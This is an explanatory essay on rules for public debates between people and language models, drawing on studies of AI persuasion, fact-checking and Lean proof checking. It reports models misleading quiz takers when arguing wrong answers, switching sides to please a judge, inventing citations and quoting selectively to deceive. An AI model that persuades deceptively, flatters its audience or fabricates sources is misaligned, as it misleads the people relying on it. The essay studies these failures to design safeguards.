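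Persuasiveness also has to be weighed against accuracy. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which either paid people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade quiz takers on questions with checkable answers. Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% correctly. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude. Claude's persuasive lead over people started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, as quiz takers became more resistant to its wrong answers.

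Methods that make a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence, which had an effect 27% larger than a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a Llama model told to use made-up information became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs out of true ones. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by less than half a point on average.

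### Wording the claim

Two debaters who interpret a claim differently can both argue well without resolving it, as happened in the Beijing debate on programming. Competitive debating often deals with this by defining terms. A motion at the 2026 EUDC, the European universities' debating championship, expressed regret that individual redemption is central to religions. The organisers added a note defining redemption as attaining salvation or spiritual reconciliation despite one's sins.

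A good claim also needs a burden of proof, a statement of what each side must show to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, added one for both sides when they adapted six championship motions for debates between language models. In the bus-lane debate, the organiser has to decide before the start whether the model loses if the shopkeeper shows that the August figures are worthless, or whether the question stays open.

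The bus-lane claim could be that the average journey took less time in the six months after the lane opened than in the same months a year earlier. Comparing the same months accounts for school holidays. This version no longer includes the claim that the lane caused the improvement, which would need further evidence, such as journey times on a similar street without a lane. The case for careful wording is based on practical experience, since Prasad and Nguyen did not compare their motions with the original versions.

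### Assigned or chosen sides

A model that can choose its side may choose the one the judge already favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with four language models and 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first recorded each model's view and kept only questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. Then they described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked the model which side it would defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when given no description of the judge.

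Assigning sides prevents this, but it can require a model to argue against its own view. The AI judge in the experiment found models more persuasive when they defended the view they had originally given. However, a second AI judge that compared single arguments preferred those written against the model's own view, rating them clearer and more relevant. The advantage in the full debates therefore doesn't seem to come from better-written arguments. The experiment used no human judges and its questions had no agreed answers, so we can't tell from it whether people would react the same way or whether the effect helps anyone find the truth.

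The position being defended can affect the verdict more than who defends it. On a typical question, the judge favoured the same position in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing. To find out who debates better, a forum should hold each debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time.

It makes more sense for a person to choose a side. The shopkeeper has watched the street every day and has reasons for opposing the lane, which would go unused if a coin toss made the shopkeeper defend it. The model can take the remaining side, then argue the opposite case against a resident who likes the lane. The audience should know that the model did not choose its position. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the instructions for an AI judge stated that the speaker had no choice of side and might be lying to win.

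### Taking turns

When debaters alternate, the second can answer everything the first has said and gets the last word. In the alternating debates of the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in every pairing of models except one. In the experiment's other format, both debaters wrote at the same time. Each could read the earlier rounds but not the opponent's current speech, so neither had an extra chance to reply. Prasad and Nguyen used the same format.

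Having both sides write at the same time works well in a text forum, but replies arrive a round late and neither side can answer the other's final speech. Banning new evidence in the final round would make this less of a problem. On a stage, debaters have to take turns, so organisers could toss a coin for the order and reverse it in a second debate.

It is sometimes useful for one side to go first. A model with access to the bus company's records should publish its figures before the shopkeeper has to say what is wrong with them, just as Alice had to state both of her totals before Bob picked one.

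### Limiting length and speed

A limit on length and speed has the strongest evidence of all the rules, because it erased the AI systems' lead over coached debaters. The experiment changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. It did not fix the number of turns, and the restricted AI systems' chats averaged 6.4 turns while the coached debaters' chats averaged 4.7. Multiplying by the average message length gives about 350 words per chat for the AI systems and 280 for the debaters. The AI systems therefore still wrote more per chat, although the two groups were equally persuasive. Fixing the number of turns would remove that difference as well.

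Limiting an AI system to short speeches doesn't guarantee an even contest. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Its human opponents wrote more, but it was at least as persuasive. The opponents were ordinary participants, so this result doesn't contradict the one for elite debaters.

Instructions alone also won't enforce a word limit. In the 2026 experiments, some models kept writing too much and others too little, so Hackenburg and colleagues reset each model's target every day. If E is the desired average length, M the average so far and p the share of the planned sample already collected, the next target is

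(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. This works for an average over thousands of messages, but it doesn't help a person faced with one very long speech, so a forum's software should reject any speech over the limit.

Word counts are an imperfect measure of how much an opponent has to answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) set separate limits on the length of a speech and the amount of quotation in it. A forum could also limit the number of checkable claims. The shopkeeper can't investigate 37 claims in an evening but might manage nine. Such a limit would keep out true information along with false, so debaters should be able to put longer evidence in the public record.

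### Asking questions

Debaters find it harder to avoid an opponent's points when the opponent can ask them questions. The shopkeeper could ask which month the journey times came from, and the answer, "August", would expose the weakness without a long explanation of statistics. Cross-examination in the theory of debate works similarly.

Researchers have tried several ways to make debaters respond to each other. Prasad and Nguyen required models to quote an opponent's exact claim before rebutting it, so that they could not attack something the opponent never said. The 2023 protocol let the judge question the debaters. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) gave a language model a set of rules for the exchange, called a formal dialogue model, and had it debate people. Because these studies combined several rules, we don't know how much questions help by themselves.

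Questions can also make the imbalance worse. A model can write ten questions while a person is reading one, and can bury a simple answer in three paragraphs. Both sides therefore need the same strict limits on the number of questions and the length of answers.

### Conceding a point

Language models are poor at telling when they are losing a debate. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates among ten models and privately asked each one after every speech how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end. Since only one side can win, the average should have been 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with estimates above 75%. Even when a model debated a copy of itself and was told its chance of winning was exactly 50%, its average estimate rose to 57.1%.

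People are overconfident as well. College debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their answers varied much more than the models' did. Letting both debaters see the models' estimates didn't help much, as the estimates still rose from 63.5% to 74.2%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but a forum can't assume that a model will give up a weak point once the evidence turns against it.

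Many experiments ban concessions. In both 2025 and 2026, Carro and colleagues told their debaters to defend their position until the end. The rule makes sense in an experiment, which needs somebody to keep defending the wrong answer. But in a public forum, it can force a model to keep defending the August figures after the shopkeeper has shown why they are misleading.

A better rule would let debaters withdraw a single claim while continuing to defend their side. They could then spend more time on the claims still in dispute. A debater might abuse this rule by conceding a trivial claim to look fair, and if the audience punishes every concession, nobody will make one. We can't learn from experiments that ban concessions how often either problem would occur.

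### Labelling AI speakers

Labelling a speaker as an AI system may do little to protect the audience from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, even though nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The study used little-known policies, on which opinions are easier to change, and it could have missed a small effect.

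Keeping the AI speaker's identity secret may not work. About three in four people who debated GPT-4 in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* recognised it as an AI system. People who thought their opponent was an AI system also moved further toward its position. They may have guessed "AI" after reading a particularly good argument, so the belief didn't necessarily make them more open to persuasion.

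The audience also needs to know who built the model, who is paying for it and what instructions it has. Residents might judge the bus-lane figures differently if the bus company were paying. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

BotBicker hides the models' names until after the vote. This makes less sense in a debate between one person and one model, where voters aren't choosing between AI brands, so the organisers can name the model's maker at the start.

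### When most speakers are models

If anyone can enter a model in a forum, models may soon outnumber people, and an audience could hear more speeches but fewer distinct arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays by five language models on the same questions. They counted a main argument as unique if it did not largely overlap with another from the same group in the same debate. By this measure, 65.3% of the people's arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

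Overlaps are more likely in a large group, so the researchers calculated the rate for equal samples of up to five essays. Suppose nine people write essays and two of them make the same argument as a third. In a random sample of five that includes the third writer, there is a 15 in 70 chance, or about 21%, that neither of the other two appears. That argument counts as 21% in the group's average.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the same argument, that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers also made this argument. Others wrote about religious purification or about cultures with different ideas of what is clean.

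Asking the models for variety raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model, but a typical model still covered only about half of the arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person made. Even when people and models made the same main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often named a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while the models tended to cite unnamed research or general principles.

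The comparison may exaggerate the variety among ordinary people. The New York Times invited its contributors, and debate editors have good reason to choose writers who disagree. Nine residents picked at random would probably repeat each other more. An unusual argument can also be a bad one, and Kim and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

The loss could still matter in a local debate. A model might make a sound general case for public transport and never mention that the baker's van now has nowhere to unload at six in the morning. Adding four more models might not reveal the baker's problem either. Automated judging could make the loss worse, since all six automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested tended to prefer essays with common arguments. A forum can protect unusual arguments by collecting them from people before any model contributes.

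### A rule sheet for the bus-lane debate

These rules are for a one-evening written debate between the shopkeeper and a language model in front of 200 residents. Nobody has tested all the rules together, and the exact limits are a matter of judgement.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| The claim is that the average bus journey on the main street took less time in the six months after the lane opened than in the same months a year earlier. The model must prove it. | Both sides argue about the same period, and the model loses if the records are unclear. |
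| The shopkeeper attacks the claim and the model defends it. A week later, the model attacks it against a resident who supports the lane. | People can use what they know, and changing the model's side helps separate its skill from the strength of the claim. |
| Both sides receive the bus company's records a week early. The shopkeeper may bring a helper and paste in prepared text. | A person needs more time than a model to search the records and write about them. |
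| The model receives no personal information about the shopkeeper or the residents. | It can't tailor its arguments to them, and the debate about journey times loses nothing. |
| Residents send in arguments before the model's first speech. The moderator puts two of them to both sides. | Local points that a model might miss get a hearing. |
| There are three rounds. In each, both sides have ten minutes to write, and their speeches appear together. | Neither side gets the second speaker's advantage, and the model gains nothing by finishing early. |
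| A speech may contain 150 words and three checkable claims. The software rejects anything over the word limit, and the moderator counts the claims. | The shopkeeper has at most nine claims to answer. |
| Every checkable claim needs a source. | The opponent and the residents can look it up. |
| After each of the first two rounds, each side asks two questions about sentences it quotes exactly. Answers may contain 40 words. | The debaters have to deal with what the other side wrote and can't bury the answer. |
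| Either side may withdraw a claim and carry on. The moderator marks it as withdrawn. | The debate can move on to the claims still in dispute. |
| The last speech may not contain new evidence. | The other side would have no chance to answer it. |
| Before the first vote, residents learn which speaker is an AI system, who made it, who is paying for it and what instructions it has. | They can look for conflicts of interest. The other limits still apply, because a label alone may not make the model less persuasive. |

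## Checking sources and quotations

Requiring a source for every claim helps only if somebody opens the source quickly. If residents learn a week later that an AI system invented a quotation, they will have already voted. Software is good at checking within seconds whether a quotation exists, but it is much worse at judging whether the quotation supports the speaker's point.

### Three faults in one speech

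Suppose the model defending the bus lane writes this:

> The bus company's annual report calls the lane "the best change to this route in 20 years". The city's traffic engineer wrote that "journey times have fallen sharply". Ticket sales on the route are up 9%.

The annual report contains no such words. The engineer did write the quoted words, but the full sentence is "Journey times have fallen sharply on Sundays and have not changed on weekdays." The ticket figure is correct, but it shows how many people took the bus, not how long they spent on it.

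A fact-checker, whether a person or a program, can find all three faults in four steps:

1. Split the speech into single claims, so that a true one can't hide a false one.
2. Find the source of each claim.
3. Look for the quotation or figure in the source.
4. Read the passage around it. Ask whether it supports the sentence, and whether the sentence helps to prove the claim under debate.

| Sentence | Source exists? | Words or figure in it? | Passage supports the sentence? | Sentence bears on journey times? |
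|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The best change to this route" | Yes | No | Not reached | Not reached |
| "Journey times have fallen sharply" | Yes | Yes | No | Not reached |
| Ticket sales up 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Splitting a speech into claims can cause errors. If the checker records "ticket sales are up 9%" without "on the route", it may look up sales for the whole city, find that they fell and reject a true claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict.

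Looking for the source exposes references that don't exist. In one example from *ReportBench* (2025), an AI research agent described a system for counting bus passengers on video and cited a web address that it had apparently made up. In another, OpenAI's Deep Research credited a real paper to someone who didn't write it.

### What a verified quotation proves

Checking that a quotation exists is the easiest step to automate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, automated this check in debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters put tags around each quotation. Software then searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

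When the researchers removed the quotations and left only arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were most accurate when they saw only quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a whole alternative story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

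An exact match proves only that the words appear in the source. The engineer's shortened sentence would pass, and so would a heading such as "A faster journey?" with its question mark removed, since the software ignores punctuation. A quotation copied in good faith but with one misspelt word would fail. The software also can't determine whether the source is reliable. Some AI judges treated unverified quotations as true despite their instructions.

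Video is even harder to check. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that marks a reference to a video frame as "verified" if the frame exists, even if it doesn't show what the debater claims. Residents may take "verified" to mean "true", so "found in the source" would be a better label for a forum to use.

### How often citations fail

Language models now usually cite real pages, but the pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software opened every link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic. The share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini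 to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 48%.

The rule sheet for the bus-lane debate allows each side nine claims. About two of the nine would lack support at Claude Opus 4.5's rate, and nearly five would at GPT-5.4's rate.

Citations became less reliable when models did more research. When GPT-5.4 was limited to two tool calls, such as web searches, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims, compared with 17% when it had 150 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts when combining many pages, which would fit the earlier finding that models told to persuade with facts became less accurate. A forum should therefore be wary of giving its AI debater unlimited searches in the hope of better evidence.

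These failure rates may be too high. The evaluating model counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements when setting it up. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been intended to cover all of them. An unsupported claim can also still be true.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Results vary so much with the questions and scoring that a forum would have to test its own debaters.

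### Systems that argue from retrieved evidence

#### DeepDebater

A forum can limit invented sources by giving debaters a fixed collection of evidence. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system built for American school and college policy debate. It draws on more than three million "cards". Each card contains a long quotation with the important parts highlighted, a full citation and a "tag", a one-line summary of what the quotation is supposed to prove. Teams of AI agents search the cards, draft an argument, criticise it and search again. Every substantive claim must be traceable to a card.

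The audience chooses the topic and watches animated speakers deliver the speeches. Volunteers can take over a whole team or join an AI team-mate for any of the eight speeches.

Five debate coaches, each with more than ten years' experience, compared parts of DeepDebater's cases with parts of human-written cases. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the system 4.32 for quality and the people 3.65. For how faithfully the tags summarised the cards, they gave the system 4.81 and the people 4.05. The coaches did not judge whole debates. In 20 simulated rounds against human cases written in advance, Google's Gemini awarded DeepDebater 17 wins. Claude, judging the same transcripts, gave it 16. GPT-4.1's reported rate of 83% isn't a whole number of wins out of 20, so it may be an average of several runs.

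Tracing a claim to a card is a weaker check than tracing it to the original publication, because a debater with a side to defend has already chosen which sentences to keep and highlight. A high faithfulness score shows that the tag matches the card, but the card may still misrepresent the article it came from.

*R-Debater* (Li and Li, 2025) presents a similar system that retrieves evidence and argumentative moves from past debates. The system scored higher than the other AI systems tested, and 20 experienced debaters rated its consistency and use of evidence favourably.

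#### The Touché debate task

In 2025, Touché, a series of competitions for argumentation software, tested whether models make good use of the evidence they retrieve. Each system debated a simulated user on 100 topics, with five replies per topic, and could search a collection of arguments. Annotators marked whether each reply satisfied four rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: quantity (enough information), quality (saying only what one has evidence for), relation (relevance) and manner (clarity).

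Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025), in *DS@GT at Touché*, entered six models with instructions to argue strictly from the retrieved evidence. GPT-4.1 had the best average of the six, satisfying the rules 70% of the time, but only 17% of its replies passed on quality. Claude Opus 4 had the highest quality score of the six, 31%, and GPT-4o had 2%. The organisers' simple comparison system scored 100% on quality and 32% on relevance. Giving a model evidence doesn't guarantee that its reply will stick to that evidence.

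In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) reanalysed the 2025 results and gave an example in which the user argued that the Earth is round. GPT-4.1 was supposed to disagree but gave more evidence for a round Earth. The official annotators failed the reply on all four rules, but six AI evaluators passed it on all four.

The researchers also report F1 scores, which are high only if an evaluator approves most of the good replies and few of the bad ones. On quality, the six models scored between 0.21 and 0.29, below the 0.38 an evaluator would get by approving every reply.

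Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Miyaguchi and colleagues paid between 0.02 and 2.7 US cents per reply, depending on the model, and estimated about the same range for evaluating each reply.

#### ED2D and its readers

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ED2D, a fact-checking system in which copies of GPT-4o debate a claim. Four agents argue that the claim is true and four that it is false. During the debate, the software picks out up to five people, things or relations in the claim, searches Wikipedia for them and labels each passage it finds as supporting, refuting or neutral. A panel of AI judges then scores both sides.

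ED2D correctly judged 77.9% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in early 2025. GPT-4o alone got 60.0% right, or 69.4% with retrieved evidence. An earlier version of the debate system, without evidence, got 74.1% right, so both the debate and the evidence seem to help. *Debating Truth* (2025) also found that opposing AI debaters checked claims more accurately than the methods it compared them with.

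Han and colleagues then showed claims to 200 people. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw ED2D's verdict with its full debate and evidence, a Snopes article, or both.

| Readers' accuracy | Claim only | With ED2D | With Snopes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True claims, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False claims, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
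| True claims, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was wrong, its readers did worse than people who had no help. Readers who also saw the correct Snopes article did at least as well as people with no help, but worse than people who saw only Snopes. Participants had a full transcript, were warned that some explanations might be unreliable, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, but this was not enough to protect them from ED2D's errors.

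ED2D is right more often than wrong, so it would still help on average. If readers met all 448 claims and reacted as these participants did, their accuracy would rise by about 8 percentage points, though this estimate is rough because each group had only 25 people. Forum organizers can't rely on this average gain, because an audience usually hears one debate, and a wrong verdict on its central claim could decide the vote.

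Reading the debates may have taught people something lasting. When they judged ten new claims without help, readers who had seen correct ED2D explanations scored 75.9%, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims.

### Fact-checking a live debate

Before software can check a spoken claim, it has to turn sound into text, identify the speaker and work out what "last week" or "earlier in the show" refers to. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) points out that the software may also have to revise a verdict when a speaker corrects a mistake on air.

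Venktesh and Setty (2024) built LiveFC, a system that does most of this within seconds. It rewrites each spoken claim to make sense on its own, turns it into questions, searches the web and past fact-checks, and decides whether the claim is right by a vote across the retrieved passages. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, it gave verdicts on 691 claims. These included all 30 that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had examined, and the system's F1 score on those 30 was 0.87.

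LiveFC's good score on 30 claims is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other 661, because professional fact-checkers tend to pick clear and important claims. The researchers admit that some of the extra claims LiveFC picked weren't worth checking. On a small test set from Factiverse, the company behind the system, its verdicts were right about 74% of the time. If a quarter of its verdicts on the presidential debate were wrong, viewers would have seen about 170 errors. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) presents a newer system that uses a small model and live web searches. It reached 76.4% accuracy on a standard set of real-world claims.

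The speed of automated fact-checking depends mostly on what the software searches. *FlashCheck* (Nanekhan, Venktesh and colleagues, 2025) checked 281 claims from a 2024 presidential debate against Wikipedia. Keeping only Wikipedia's factual sentences and compressing the index cut the delay per claim from 695 to 203 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, with little loss of accuracy. But the copy of Wikipedia dated from January 2024, so it couldn't be used to check claims about later events.

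Searching the live web takes longer. The browser tool in *Verify as You Go* (2026) took 8 to 17 seconds per claim, and controversial claims often needed several rounds of searching. LiveFC found a claim about every eight seconds in the 90-minute presidential debate, so a slow checker would have to handle several claims at once. In the written bus-lane debate, checking three claims per speech would take less than a minute, and the next round lasts ten minutes.

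*CLAIMGATE* (2026), which checks spoken legal and medical claims, has two features worth copying. Fast filters discard speech that contains no checkable claim, so the main model, which takes about two seconds, runs only when needed. The system can also return "not covered" when its sources don't settle a claim. A forum with only "true" and "false" labels has to guess in those cases, and a wrong guess can mislead readers, as ED2D's did. Organisers could also let people review automatic verdicts before the audience sees them, much as the public rates AI-written corrections on X.

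### When every quotation is genuine

A speaker can mislead an audience using only accurate quotations. Suppose the model quotes five passengers from the bus company's survey who say their journeys are faster. The quotations are accurate and relevant, but 40 other passengers said their journeys were slower. A fact-checker who starts from the speech would approve all five quotations, because the other 40 responses aren't in it.

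Common measures of citation quality also miss this. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and thoroughness as the share of all possible supporting citations that the writer gave. A speech can score 100% on both while leaving out every source that contradicts it.

Wang and colleagues studied the problem with 6,614 YouTube videos, about a third of them scams. One video offered free gift cards through a fake code generator that required viewers to install an app. Another described an ordinary rewards scheme in which using apps earned credits toward gift cards. A speaker could make either video look like the other while quoting it accurately. For each video, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write three arguments for the wrong verdict, using only genuine quotations and frames. They then measured the misled rate, the share of a judge's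 initially correct verdicts that become wrong after it reads such an argument.

In ScamCourt, one AI debater argues that a video is a scam and another argues that it isn't. Each replies to the other, and software checks their citations before an AI judge decides. ScamCourt resisted misleading arguments better than larger models did. Having an opponent may not fully explain this result, because the researchers had also trained the judge on such debates, and it could see the original video.

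The debates about science-fiction stories give more direct evidence that an opponent helps. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read through all the mistakes and found that in 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. These advisers quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Judges could ask questions, but they couldn't tell whether an adviser was hiding evidence.

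An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage, but may not find it. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the matter, but the debater never used it.

An opponent is therefore probably better than a fact-checker at exposing selective evidence, if the opponent has the full source and enough time to search it. None of these studies gave the same misleading speeches to both, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Opponents and fact-checkers also make different mistakes. The shopkeeper has a reason to look for the 40 unhappy passengers but may select evidence too, while a fact-checker can apply the same test to both sides.

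Two simple rules would make the opponent's job easier. The software could show the sentences before and after every quotation, so readers would immediately see the engineer's words about Sundays. The forum could also require anyone quoting from a survey to publish all the answers and explain how they chose which to quote. The shopkeeper could then count the other passengers without first suspecting that any had been left out.

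## Checking the reasoning

A speech's conclusion can be wrong even when every figure in the speech is correct. Suppose the full records show that the average bus journey took 20 minutes in the six months after the lane opened and 22 minutes in the same months a year earlier. The model concludes that the lane saved two minutes. But the bus company also closed three stops that spring, which would speed up the buses too. A fact-checker who looks up both averages will approve them, because the mistake is in crediting the lane with the whole difference.

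The residents might want to know whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether anyone understands the argument, and whether the reason the model gave is what produced its answer. These are separate questions. Software can confirm every step of a proof that no person has understood. A model can also give a good argument for the lane even if the bus company's name in its instructions was the main influence on its answer.

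### Does the conclusion follow?

In mathematics, software can check reasoning almost completely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

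A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives an example that fits on one line:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

In Lean, the statement 1 + 1 = 2 can be proved with the single command "rfl", which means that both sides come to the same value. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, works out both sides, gets 2 each time and accepts the proof. With 1 + 1 = 3, it would get two different numbers and report an error.

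In longer proofs, each step has to fit the one before. Suppose a proof already contains the results "if the lane is shut, the number 12 bus takes Mill Road" and "the lane is shut". Lean treats the "if" statement as a function that takes a proof that the lane is shut and returns a proof that the bus takes Mill Road. The kernel compares what the function needs with what the author has supplied. These match, so the step passes. A proof that the lane is busy would not match, and the kernel would reject the step however reasonable it sounded.

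Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be useful in a debate. People needed about 20 work-years to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales reports that it took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

A proof can still assume what it is supposed to prove. To guard against this, a Lean tool called Comparator takes one file with the statement, another with the proof, and a list of the axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the proof may use. It can also run the proof through a second kernel in case the first has a bug. Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through.

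#### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easy it is to get the statement wrong. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

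People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required a, b and c to be the same positive number, they would only have to prove that 2aⁿ never equals aⁿ, which takes a line or two. Lean would accept the proof, and the author could wrongly announce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

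Readers can also assume that a check covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. An audience told that "the proof comes with Lean code" would probably assume the whole conjecture was settled.

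Reading the statement of a formally proved theorem can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. The blogger considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against one that would make it easier to prove.

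#### The Yang–Mills proof

The most prominent test of these limits came in October 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI proof, written in Lean, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), and physicists use it to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The theory "exists" if it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* had set out the problem for a million-dollar prize, which also requires a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof does not cover the mass gap.

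Five outside experts, including Jaffe and chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the work. They relied on the computer to check that the steps were valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas and colleagues had said in a statement of 3 November that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

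The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, a company might promise that the number 12 bus will arrive by nine, but prove only that some bus will. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The announced claim was therefore correct, but the original Lean check could not have established it.

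The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. A proof checker could not detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

The decision to withhold the material during the review was controversial. Douglas and colleagues still think that a short, fixed delay is useful, because the result can then be published with an account of what it establishes. But they want physicists to settle the policy in an open discussion, and until then they will not delay any releases. On 25 November they released all the remaining OpenAI material, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. A forum that plans to debate a technical claim has the same choice. Waiting two weeks gives experts time to check the wording, but also keeps the material from opponents who might find other faults.

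### Does anyone understand the argument?

The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and found that it needed only minor corrections. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the speaker presenting it doesn't understand it. But in a debate, someone has to answer questions about the argument, see which cases it applies to and notice if it proves something slightly different from the claim. A speaker who only reads out the argument can't do any of this. The opponent needs to understand the argument too, since obfuscated arguments win because the opponent can't find the flaw.

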